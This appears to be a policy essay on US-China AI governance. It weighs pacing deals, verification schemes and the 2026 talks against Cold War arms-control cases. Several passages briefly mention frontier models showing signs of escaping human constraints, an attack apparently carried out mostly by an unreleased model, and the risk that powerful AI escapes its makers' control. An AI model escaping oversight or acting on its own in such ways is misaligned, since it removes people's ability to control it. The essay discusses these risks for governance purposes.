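The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went much further in November 2026. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. An essay doesn't bind the government, and a country that is behind has an obvious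 motive to call for caution. But it would be strange for the Party to tell its own officials that AI might kill everyone if it thought the idea was a foreign trick.

The Party also has a selfish reason to worry. As the Center for American Progress points out, a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Party's rule, and Party leaders probably think an American lab is more likely than a Chinese one to release such a system. If so, China would want limits on American developers even while it was behind, and it would value American caution.

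Chinese commentators are much more suspicious of American proposals to slow down. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, collects their views for the state newspaper Global Times. They see little difference between Amodei, who wants to slow down, and the Republican leaders who refuse, because they think both want to contain China and keep the American lead. This is unfair to Amodei's motives, but he does say that he wants to preserve the lead, so Chinese readers can object to his position without misunderstanding it.

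Chinese officials constantly complain about export controls, yet in September 2025 China's internet regulator again told companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. This suggests that Beijing valued independence more than immediate computing power. It may now value the chips more, because Chinese labs have had serious trouble since Washington restricted remote access in November 2026.

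### Trading the threat of throttling for a deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that Beijing will never sign a pacing deal that fixes it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to throttle China's AI development, and to give up that threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries slow down.

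The kind of slowdown a deal requires matters a great deal. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries agree to move at half speed. The gap in capability stays the same, but Chinese labs need 12 months to reach the level American labs have today. A deal that treats both sides equally on paper would double China's delay. This is close to the pacing Amodei wants, since he hopes to keep the American lead intact.

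China could accept limits that let it catch up, because it would not be agreeing to lose. Suppose both countries agree not to build models more than 12 months of progress beyond today's best American one. American labs would reach that ceiling in 12 months and Chinese labs in 18, and after that they would be equal. Alternatively, American labs could wait six months for the Chinese labs, and both could then advance together. Under either arrangement, the United States would give up its lead in capability, but it could keep its lead in compute and run far more copies of equally good models.

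The threat of export controls is meant to make a shared ceiling on AI attractive to China. If the controls held Chinese labs to half the American pace, the gap would keep growing, and a shared ceiling would look better than that. Washington would give up less than it seems, because it might have trouble keeping its lead anyway.

This approach uses American strength before the race is won, so it avoids much of the commitment problem. Some of the problem remains, because Washington could bring back the controls after China had slowed down. The two sides could reduce this risk by moving in small steps. For example, the United States might license a fixed number of chips every three months, as long as inspectors found that Chinese labs were keeping to the limits. Neither side could then gain much by cheating in any one quarter.

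The larger problem is that Washington can't both keep the controls and trade them away. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement, and expect something in between. If the government enforces the controls whatever China does, Beijing has no reason to offer anything in return. If it relaxes them in exchange for tariff concessions or farm exports, it can no longer trade them for safety. Amodei's wish to coordinate with China while keeping the controls protects the American lead but rules out the most valuable concession the United States could offer.

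Beijing would also need to believe that the United States would keep restraining itself. American public opinion may help, because a promise to slow down is easier to believe when voters want it kept. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly.

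### Agreeing limits before anyone has won

If a growing lead makes promises less believable, the best time for an agreement may be before anyone has a lead. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is already the rational choice for each state. The campaign group Pause AI, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, wants a treaty that China also signs, and thinks China should welcome one that guarantees everyone else will stop too.

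On September 8, 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This would be a decisive argument against pausing if China were determined to race whatever the United States did. But if China races only because it expects the United States to, as in a trust dilemma, each government could use the same excuse forever. Each would need a way to find out what the other is doing, and the proposals for this differ enormously in how much they require.

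Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress proposed modest steps: an "AI red phone" for urgent safety problems, a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a regular working group on pacing, publication of both countries' research on alignment and control, and a joint statement by the two presidents. It wanted the American side to begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack. None of this requires much trust. Even if only the United States published its safety research, it could still benefit, because Chinese developers might use the research to make their models safer.

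Andrade would add three red lines: no AI system should improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks on its own. Developers would test each frontier model against these limits before releasing it, using tests that the American and Chinese safety institutes designed together. He thinks this is feasible because only about two dozen organizations in the two countries work at the frontier, compared with the 50,000 exporters that American trade rules had to cover. But testing just before release could be too late, since the Hugging Face attack came mostly from an unreleased model. Inspectors would also need access to models inside the labs.

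In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. According to one reader's summary, *Contain and Verify* proposes a treaty of "mutual containment", in which both countries limit AI development and check each other, and wider use of defensive measures. It points out that even if the United States built safe, powerful AI first, other countries could still build their own later. The winner would therefore still need a system like this.

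In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) made the more unusual suggestion that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI lab. If both owned the leading project, neither would have to fear the other's victory. Each would still have to make sure that the other had no secret lab, and military officials on both sides would hate sharing the technology.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has the most demanding plan. Its draft agreement of November 2025 would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model. Anyone who owns chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, an Nvidia model from 2022, would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors monitor.

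The threshold is as low as 16 chips because even a fairly small cluster could reach the compute limit quickly. At typical efficiency, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. A thousand would need only about a month, and they would fit in an ordinary building. Inspectors would therefore have to account for nearly every advanced chip in both countries, including any that smugglers had already moved.

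Limiting chips is not enough either. If better methods tripled what developers get from each operation every year, a training run at the legal limit would, after three years, match one 27 times larger using today's methods. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods. This restriction is the hardest part to verify, because a few researchers can develop an idea with a handful of chips.

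| Proposal | What each side gives up | What the other side must check |
|---|---|---|
| Center for American Progress: red phone, definitions, shared safety research | Almost nothing | Very little |
| Andrade: three red lines | Models that fail agreed tests | Test results, and whether labs are hiding models |
| Goldstein and Salib, 2026: mutual pacing | Speed; for the United States, also the threat of throttling | How fast labs are advancing and how they use their chips |
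| Goldstein and Salib, 2025: joint lab | A separate national project at the frontier | Whether the other side has a secret lab |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute: a halt | All training above a low limit, and much research | Nearly every advanced chip, and researchers' work |

States can do some of the checking on a rival's compliance alone, for example by tracking chip sales and watching data centers from space. This works best for a limit on the very largest training runs, which need enormous buildings and a lot of electricity. Verifying a limit on smaller runs requires the rival's cooperation. A mutual slowdown at the frontier is therefore much easier to verify than a complete halt, though it provides less protection if smaller models become dangerous.

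Waiting until one side has won would not remove the need for these checks. The leader could tolerate more cheating for a while, but people everywhere could still suffer if the follower eventually built dangerous AI in secret. If the United States won, it would also have to let Chinese inspectors into its labs to convince Beijing that it had slowed down.

### The talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk without waiting for a decisive American lead. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, AI was on the agenda alongside trade, Taiwan and Iran. Bessent named weaponization and runaway AI as the risks they needed to discuss. The summit led to a round of talks on AI in September.

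Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called those talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* says Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led them in New York. Holding AI talks within trade negotiations could make it easier to exchange chips for limits on AI, since the same people handle both. It could also make safety another bargaining item alongside tariffs.

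Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Afterward, *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced that the two countries had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House gave much the same account but added that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", while Xinhua kept calling it artificial intelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other.

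A hotline between governments is of little use if companies don't tell their governments what has happened. The Hugging Face attack would be an obvious case for using one, but OpenAI raised the alarm later than the victim did. Even so, analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating, although the summit produced no major breakthrough. China publicly welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

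In November, Bessent told members of the National Committee on US-China Relations that the new round of talks was under way on Trump's instructions. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) that Bessent said the two governments were still building direct channels to warn each other promptly of a serious incident, so the hotline was unfinished six weeks after the September announcement.

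Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. The clearest result came the next day, when Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

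This goes beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also very hard to verify, because the same drone can fly with or without a person approving each strike, and a foreign observer could not tell which. The word "involved" is weak too, since it covers an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice.

Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the United States and China had still not resolved their dispute over AI chips and export controls. Washington's rule on remote access took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the truce between the two countries.

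The talks are good evidence against the strongest version of the seventh premise, that China will agree to nothing until it has clearly lost. China accepted a regular dialogue, an incident channel and a principle for military AI when American models were only months ahead, short of a 12-to-24-month lead.

But China and the United States each gave up very little in these agreements. No lab had to slow down or admit foreign inspectors. A government that is only slightly behind might accept a hotline but refuse a limit on training until it is far behind, or refuse one however far behind it is. We can't tell from the 2026 talks which of these is true.

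They also leave the effect of American pressure unclear. Beall would say that export controls brought China into talks, and the United States had a large lead in compute throughout. But the Council on Foreign Relations observes that China had long wanted a dialogue on AI safety, so it may have needed no pressure to agree to one. The new chip rule did not stop the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing may have felt too weak to walk out, or it may have had so little at stake in the guardrails that the rule made no difference.

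Both governments would learn more about whether the other would accept limits from a small exchange that required each to give something up. Washington could offer to license a limited number of chips for export to China if each country let the other's experts observe safety tests on one unreleased model. If Beijing refused even that, the argument for building a larger lead before negotiating would look stronger. If it accepted, Washington could ask for a little more in the next round without having to win the race first.

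## What happened when states sought arms limits from a position of strength?

The idea that a democracy should get ahead first and negotiate afterwards is much older than AI. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state from 1949 to 1953, argued that the West had to build up its strength before talks with Moscow could achieve anything, a policy that became known as negotiating from strength. Its fullest statement is NSC-68, a secret 1950 strategy paper drafted under Acheson's planning director, Paul Nitze. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, the drafters hoped that restored American strength would induce the Soviet Union to accept coexistence on tolerable terms. In the longer run they wanted the Soviet system to change, preferably through forces inside Soviet society. Amodei's entente, which combines military pressure with an offer of shared benefits, follows much the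 same plan.

Nitze knew that a position of strength did not guarantee success. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, he noted in 1954 that the United States' practical monopoly in deliverable atomic bombs had not stopped Stalin from approving North Korea's attack on the South in 1950. He concluded that the country also needed stronger conventional forces. Five Cold War cases give a better idea of what a lead can achieve in arms negotiations.

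### The atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan

For four years after the summer of 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of the country's wartime science program, had warned that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, and that only international agreements could then provide security.

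On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American offer to a United Nations commission. An international authority would take over all dangerous nuclear activities, including the control of uranium. Once it was working, the United States would destroy its bombs. Baruch based the plan on an earlier report by Acheson and David Lilienthal, but made a large change by adding enforcement. According to a history by the US Energy Department's OSTI, the report had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting mistrust of Moscow, while Baruch demanded "immediate and certain" punishment of violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council.

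Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and Washington would disarm before the authority was in place. Baruch's order raised the commitment problem, because Moscow would have to stop its bomb project and admit inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs, then trust them to disarm later. Under Gromyko's order, the Americans would give up their advantage and trust the Soviets to accept inspection afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that Stalin would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty, or terms that might lock in the American advantage even briefly.

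Stalin made a small concession in November 1946, when he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. One of his scientific advisers had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, calls it doubtful that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Ten countries in the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

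Stalin had started a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. If Gromyko was right, Stalin would have rejected the plan even if Baruch had offered fairer terms.

The American nuclear monopoly does not seem to have made Stalin more willing to compromise, although American diplomats had hoped it would. The historian David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, finds that it made Stalin more cautious about war, but also more stubborn in negotiations because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure.

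An advocate of racing could reply that the American atomic monopoly was never a decisive lead. In May 1949 an American military committee concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be far more decisive than the monopoly was. The reply is fair, and it means no country has yet tested what an overwhelming lead would do.

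### The hydrogen bomb test of 1952

After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, American officials debated whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which would be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. Nobody yet knew how to make one. In October two physicists on the government's advisory committee, Enrico Fermi and I.I. Rabi, suggested that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build the weapon. They thought other countries could detect a test from a distance, so the pledge would not require the Soviets to allow inspections.

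McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, found no evidence that anyone proposed a mutual ban on the hydrogen bomb to President Truman. In a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books, he describes the seven-minute meeting in January 1950 at which Truman decided to go ahead with the bomb. Truman asked whether the Russians could build it, and when everyone nodded, he said that the United States had no choice. Bundy thinks this was the right answer to the question Truman's advisers gave him, which was whether to race or abstain alone.

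Bush raised the idea again in May 1952, as a member of a State Department panel on disarmament that J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record him suggesting, only as an illustration, that the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. One official objected that a deal without inspections would undermine the American position that disclosure and verification had to come first in any disarmament plan.

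The panel then recommended postponing the first test, scheduled for November. Its members argued that a success would prove the weapon was possible and make the Soviets hurry to match it. They also thought the United States had enough of a lead in ordinary atomic bombs to risk waiting.

Nitze opposed the panel's advice. He expected the Soviets to use a ban to catch up and then break it, and he doubted that the United States would always be able to detect violations from outside. He also thought that getting the hydrogen bomb first might intimidate Moscow into accepting disarmament. The case for winning the AI race first and restraining AI afterwards follows the same reasoning. Acheson and the defense secretary rejected the panel's advice in October, and Truman never saw it.

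The United States exploded a ten-megaton hydrogen device on November 1, 1952. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb nine months later and a fully modern design in November 1955, so the American lead lasted nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test one counts. The lead produced no disarmament agreement. The two countries banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963, without inspectors, but by then both had hydrogen bombs.

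Lewis Strauss, the official who had pressed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, thought that a delay could have left the United States at Moscow's mercy. The physicist Herbert York compared the American and Soviet programs years later and disagreed. He concluded that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, they would have had time to build an equivalent weapon, with a much larger stock of atomic bombs to protect them meanwhile. Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks no president could have escaped severe political damage if the Soviets had seemed to break through while the Americans abstained. This suggests that a country may need a larger lead to make a pause politically possible than to make it safe.

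Nobody knows how Stalin would have answered, because the United States never asked him. Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have agreed, and there is no evidence that the Soviet government hesitated over its own hydrogen bomb. The case is much better evidence of how the leading state in an arms race behaves than of how the state behind it does.

### Multiple-warhead missiles

In the late 1960s the United States developed the MIRV, a set of warheads that a single missile carries and sends to different targets. MIRVs make it more tempting to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one missile in its silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fired its whole force could destroy only half of the other side's missiles. With ten, it could threaten all 1,000 by firing 200.

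By 1970 the United States was ready to deploy MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not begun to test them. The two countries were then starting the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). That March, Spiers advised in a secret State Department memo, *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (1970), that a MIRV ban, together with very low limits on missile defenses, would serve American security best.

President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, rejected a complete ban on MIRV testing and deployment, according to *Nixon and Arms Control*. In the talks, the Americans offered a ban tied to inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let them learn how to make the weapon. Arms Control Wonk (2009) quotes the memoirs of the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in which Kissinger jokes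 that Moscow was very smart to suggest banning something that only the Americans had. Dobrynin says the White House knew that its inspection condition was unacceptable to Moscow. He was not a neutral witness, but the State Department memo partly supports him, because it shows that American officials saw the case for a ban and that the White House chose otherwise.

The first SALT agreements, in 1972, strictly limited missile defenses but did not limit MIRVs, which let one missile carry warheads for several targets. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs the following year and soon deployed them on missiles larger than the American ones. By the end of the decade, many American strategists feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of the country's land-based missiles.

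Kissinger said in 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world." Arms Control Wonk (2016) argues that this regret lacked candor and that Kissinger and every other key participant had understood the consequences. The historian Stephan Kieninger, in a paper for the Wilson Center, puts more weight on a miscalculation. He argues that Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how fast the Soviet program would advance, which gave Moscow a chance to overtake the United States.

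The two explanations are compatible, since a leading state can know that its rival will catch up and still want the advantage in the meantime. Better intelligence might have prevented the mistake if it was one of timing, but not if Nixon and Kissinger simply preferred a few years of superiority to a ban. This is the most discouraging of the five cases for someone who expects the winner of an AI race to restrain itself, because the American lead was real, the rival was willing to discuss a ban, though on terms that suited itself, and the government's own experts had recommended keeping the option of a ban open.

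### Missiles in Europe

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. The United States had nothing comparable there. In December 1979 NATO announced that it would deploy 572 American missiles starting in 1983, and offered to negotiate in the meantime. Two years later President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped all its missiles of this type.

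The threat alone did not work. Moscow refused Reagan's terms, and its negotiators walked out when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983. The two governments agreed in January 1985 to resume talks, and in December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. According to a Brookings history, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the end of the three-year elimination period. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States. The treaty was also the first to let each country's inspectors work on the other's soil, as the Carnegie Endowment (2007) notes.

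Reagan's admirers credit his policy of "peace through strength" for the INF Treaty. The timing gives them some support, because Moscow agreed to return to the talks when the American missiles were already arriving in Europe, two months before Gorbachev took power. Without those missiles, NATO would also have had much less to trade for the Soviet SS-20s.

On the other side, The New Republic treats the belief that Reagan's toughness won the Cold War as a myth. The timing also supports this view. NATO's plan and Reagan's offer were much the same in 1983 as in 1987, but in 1983 the Soviet leadership walked out of the talks. Under Gorbachev, it dropped its demand to count British and French missiles, stopped making the deal conditional on limits to American missile defense research, and accepted inspections that Soviet leaders had refused for decades.

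A third possible explanation is patient diplomacy. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Kieninger describes how Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, tried to re-engage the Soviet Union step by step, believing that solving small problems would make the big ones easier. Shultz refused to let the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan block a missile treaty. Suri, in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, reviews a decade of work by historians and finds them still debating the relative importance of personalities, ideas and material pressures.

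Most plausibly, the deployment made a trade possible and Gorbachev decided to make it. Either way, the treaty is a poor precedent for bargaining from a lead. NATO started behind in this class of weapon, and it removed the Soviet advantage instead of building a lasting one of its own. It also said from the start what it would accept in exchange for its missiles, and then gave them all up. Goldstein and Salib's plan to trade away the threat of throttling China is the AI proposal closest to this. Amodei's wish to negotiate while keeping export controls is quite different.

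### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace in December 1953, a year after the hydrogen bomb test. He proposed that the nuclear powers contribute material to an international agency, which would help other countries use it for electricity, medicine and farming. The United States then supplied reactors, fuel and training in return for promises not to use them for weapons.

The bargain left lasting institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, with the Soviet Union as a member, and its inspectors now check civilian nuclear sites around the world. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 built on the same exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promised access to peaceful technology and talks on their own disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries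 might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine countries have them today.

But the program also spread the knowledge and equipment needed to build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States, after promising peaceful use. It is hard to say whether the bargain prevented more bombs than it helped countries build, because the United States had also promised to protect many of the countries that did not build them, such as West Germany and Japan.

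One weakness of the program as a model for Amodei's entente is that its benefits won promises from countries that were not competing for the lead. The Soviet Union already had its own bombs and reactors, so it did not need to give up anything for a share in American ones, and it soon offered nuclear help to its own friends. China similarly has its own frontier models and might become a rival supplier instead of a customer.

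AI has one advantage over reactors, because an American company that sells access to a model over the internet can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, while a country that receives a reactor keeps it whatever it does next. The advantage disappears if the company hands over the weights, and distillation reduces it.

### When did the limits come?

| Weapon or technology | Who was ahead | What blocked early limits | What came later |
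|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1946 | United States, sole owner | Who would disarm first | No ban |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1952 | United States, by nine months to three years | Washington never made an offer | A ban on atmospheric tests in 1963, when both had the weapon |
| MIRVs, 1970 | United States, by several years | Inspections, and the value of the lead | A tentative ceiling of 1,320 launchers in 1974, after Soviet tests |
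| Missiles in Europe, 1979 | Soviet Union | Moscow would not give up its advantage | A complete ban in 1987, after both had deployed |
| Civilian nuclear technology, 1953 | The nuclear powers, over everyone else | India, among others, kept the option of a bomb | The Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, with some countries outside it |

In all four contests between the superpowers, limits came only after both sides had the weapon, and never while one side had a clear lead. Before then, the leader was reluctant to give up its advantage, and the follower was reluctant to make that advantage permanent. Once both had the weapon, they could trade similar concessions. NATO's plan for Europe comes closest to showing that a threat can succeed without being carried out, but Moscow signed only after NATO had carried out much of the plan.

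Strength helped produce restraint in weaker countries. Most governments without nuclear weapons accepted a treaty that let five countries keep theirs. This supports the part of the entente plan in which a coalition recruits one country at a time, but it is weak evidence about whether the coalition's main rival would ever join.

These are only five cases, and four of them involve the same two countries, so parity may not fully explain the outcomes. Stalin led the Soviet Union during the first two contests, and Gorbachev led it when the fourth ended. Leaders also learned from experience. According to Holloway, by the mid-1950s the leaders of the nuclear powers all understood that nuclear war was unacceptable, and each knew that the others understood it. This understanding came from hydrogen bomb tests that frightened even the governments that carried them out. It was not enough by itself. At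 the 1955 Geneva summit, Eisenhower tried hard to explain the danger to the Soviet leaders, but the summit produced no major agreement.

Defenders of racing first could object that the strategy may never have had a proper trial, because the United States never made a generous offer while it was ahead. Baruch's plan had the United States disarm last, Truman's government made no offer on the hydrogen bomb, and Nixon's government attached a condition that Moscow was sure to refuse. This is true, but it also weakens their case, because the strategy depends on the leader making a generous offer and the United States failed to make one all three times.

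### How far do the cases apply to AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons scholars have drawn from nuclear history, reports a warning by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals cannot be expected to find an AI proposal fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. This lesson doesn't depend on any special feature of nuclear weapons, and it applies directly to pacing AI development in a way that would keep China permanently six months behind.

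Other lessons are harder to transfer because the technologies differ physically. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy relies on a known set of techniques and on particular materials that only some countries have. A bomb is also expensive and hard to conceal, while AI weapons may be cheap and easy to hide. This is right about finished models. Inspectors could watch the superpowers destroy missiles and count what was left, but a company can't prove a model is gone by deleting it, because a copy may exist elsewhere. It is less true of training a frontier model, which still takes enormous numbers of chips. Any AI treaty would therefore have to control chips and training more than finished models.

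Limits on AI would also be harder to verify. Fermi, Rabi and Bush could propose a ban without inspectors because other countries can detect a thermonuclear explosion from a distance, whereas training a dangerous model produces no such signal.

The history of MIRVs suggests that states can also lose the chance to verify a limit. In 1970 each side could have policed a ban on MIRV tests by watching the other's missile flights from a distance. Once the tests were over, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads sat under a missile's nose cone. Something similar could happen with AI as better methods let smaller data centers train dangerous models. A government that waits until it has a commanding lead may find that it can no longer verify the limits it wanted to negotiate.

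Private ownership of AI changes the politics of restraint. Truman could decide on the hydrogen bomb in seven minutes because his government controlled the program. An American president who promised Beijing a slowdown would have to make several competing companies keep the promise, though they earn money from the technology it would restrict. However, the public can take part in the argument about AI. Bundy blames secrecy for much of what went wrong in 1950, since it kept Fermi and Rabi's idea from anyone who might have fought for it.

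There is also little political support for anything like an IAEA for AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, does not mention an AI agency. This could change quickly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* says that between 1944 and 1951, the bomb's spectacular impact and a general sense of crisis led governments to seriously consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. A severe AI accident might have the same effect.

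The greatest difference between AI and atomic bombs is that AI may itself escape control. The United States could store its bombs for four years while it waited for Stalin to change his mind, with no risk that they would act on their own. A country that builds ever stronger AI to bargain from strength risks losing control of it every month that it keeps building, even if its rival does nothing.

The danger of losing control of AI could make the country that is behind easier to persuade than Stalin was. Stalin had good reason to want a bomb of his own, because it would protect him from the American one. But an AI that its makers can't control would protect nobody. If Beijing believes this, then unlike Moscow in 1946, it has a reason to accept limits, however far ahead the United States is.
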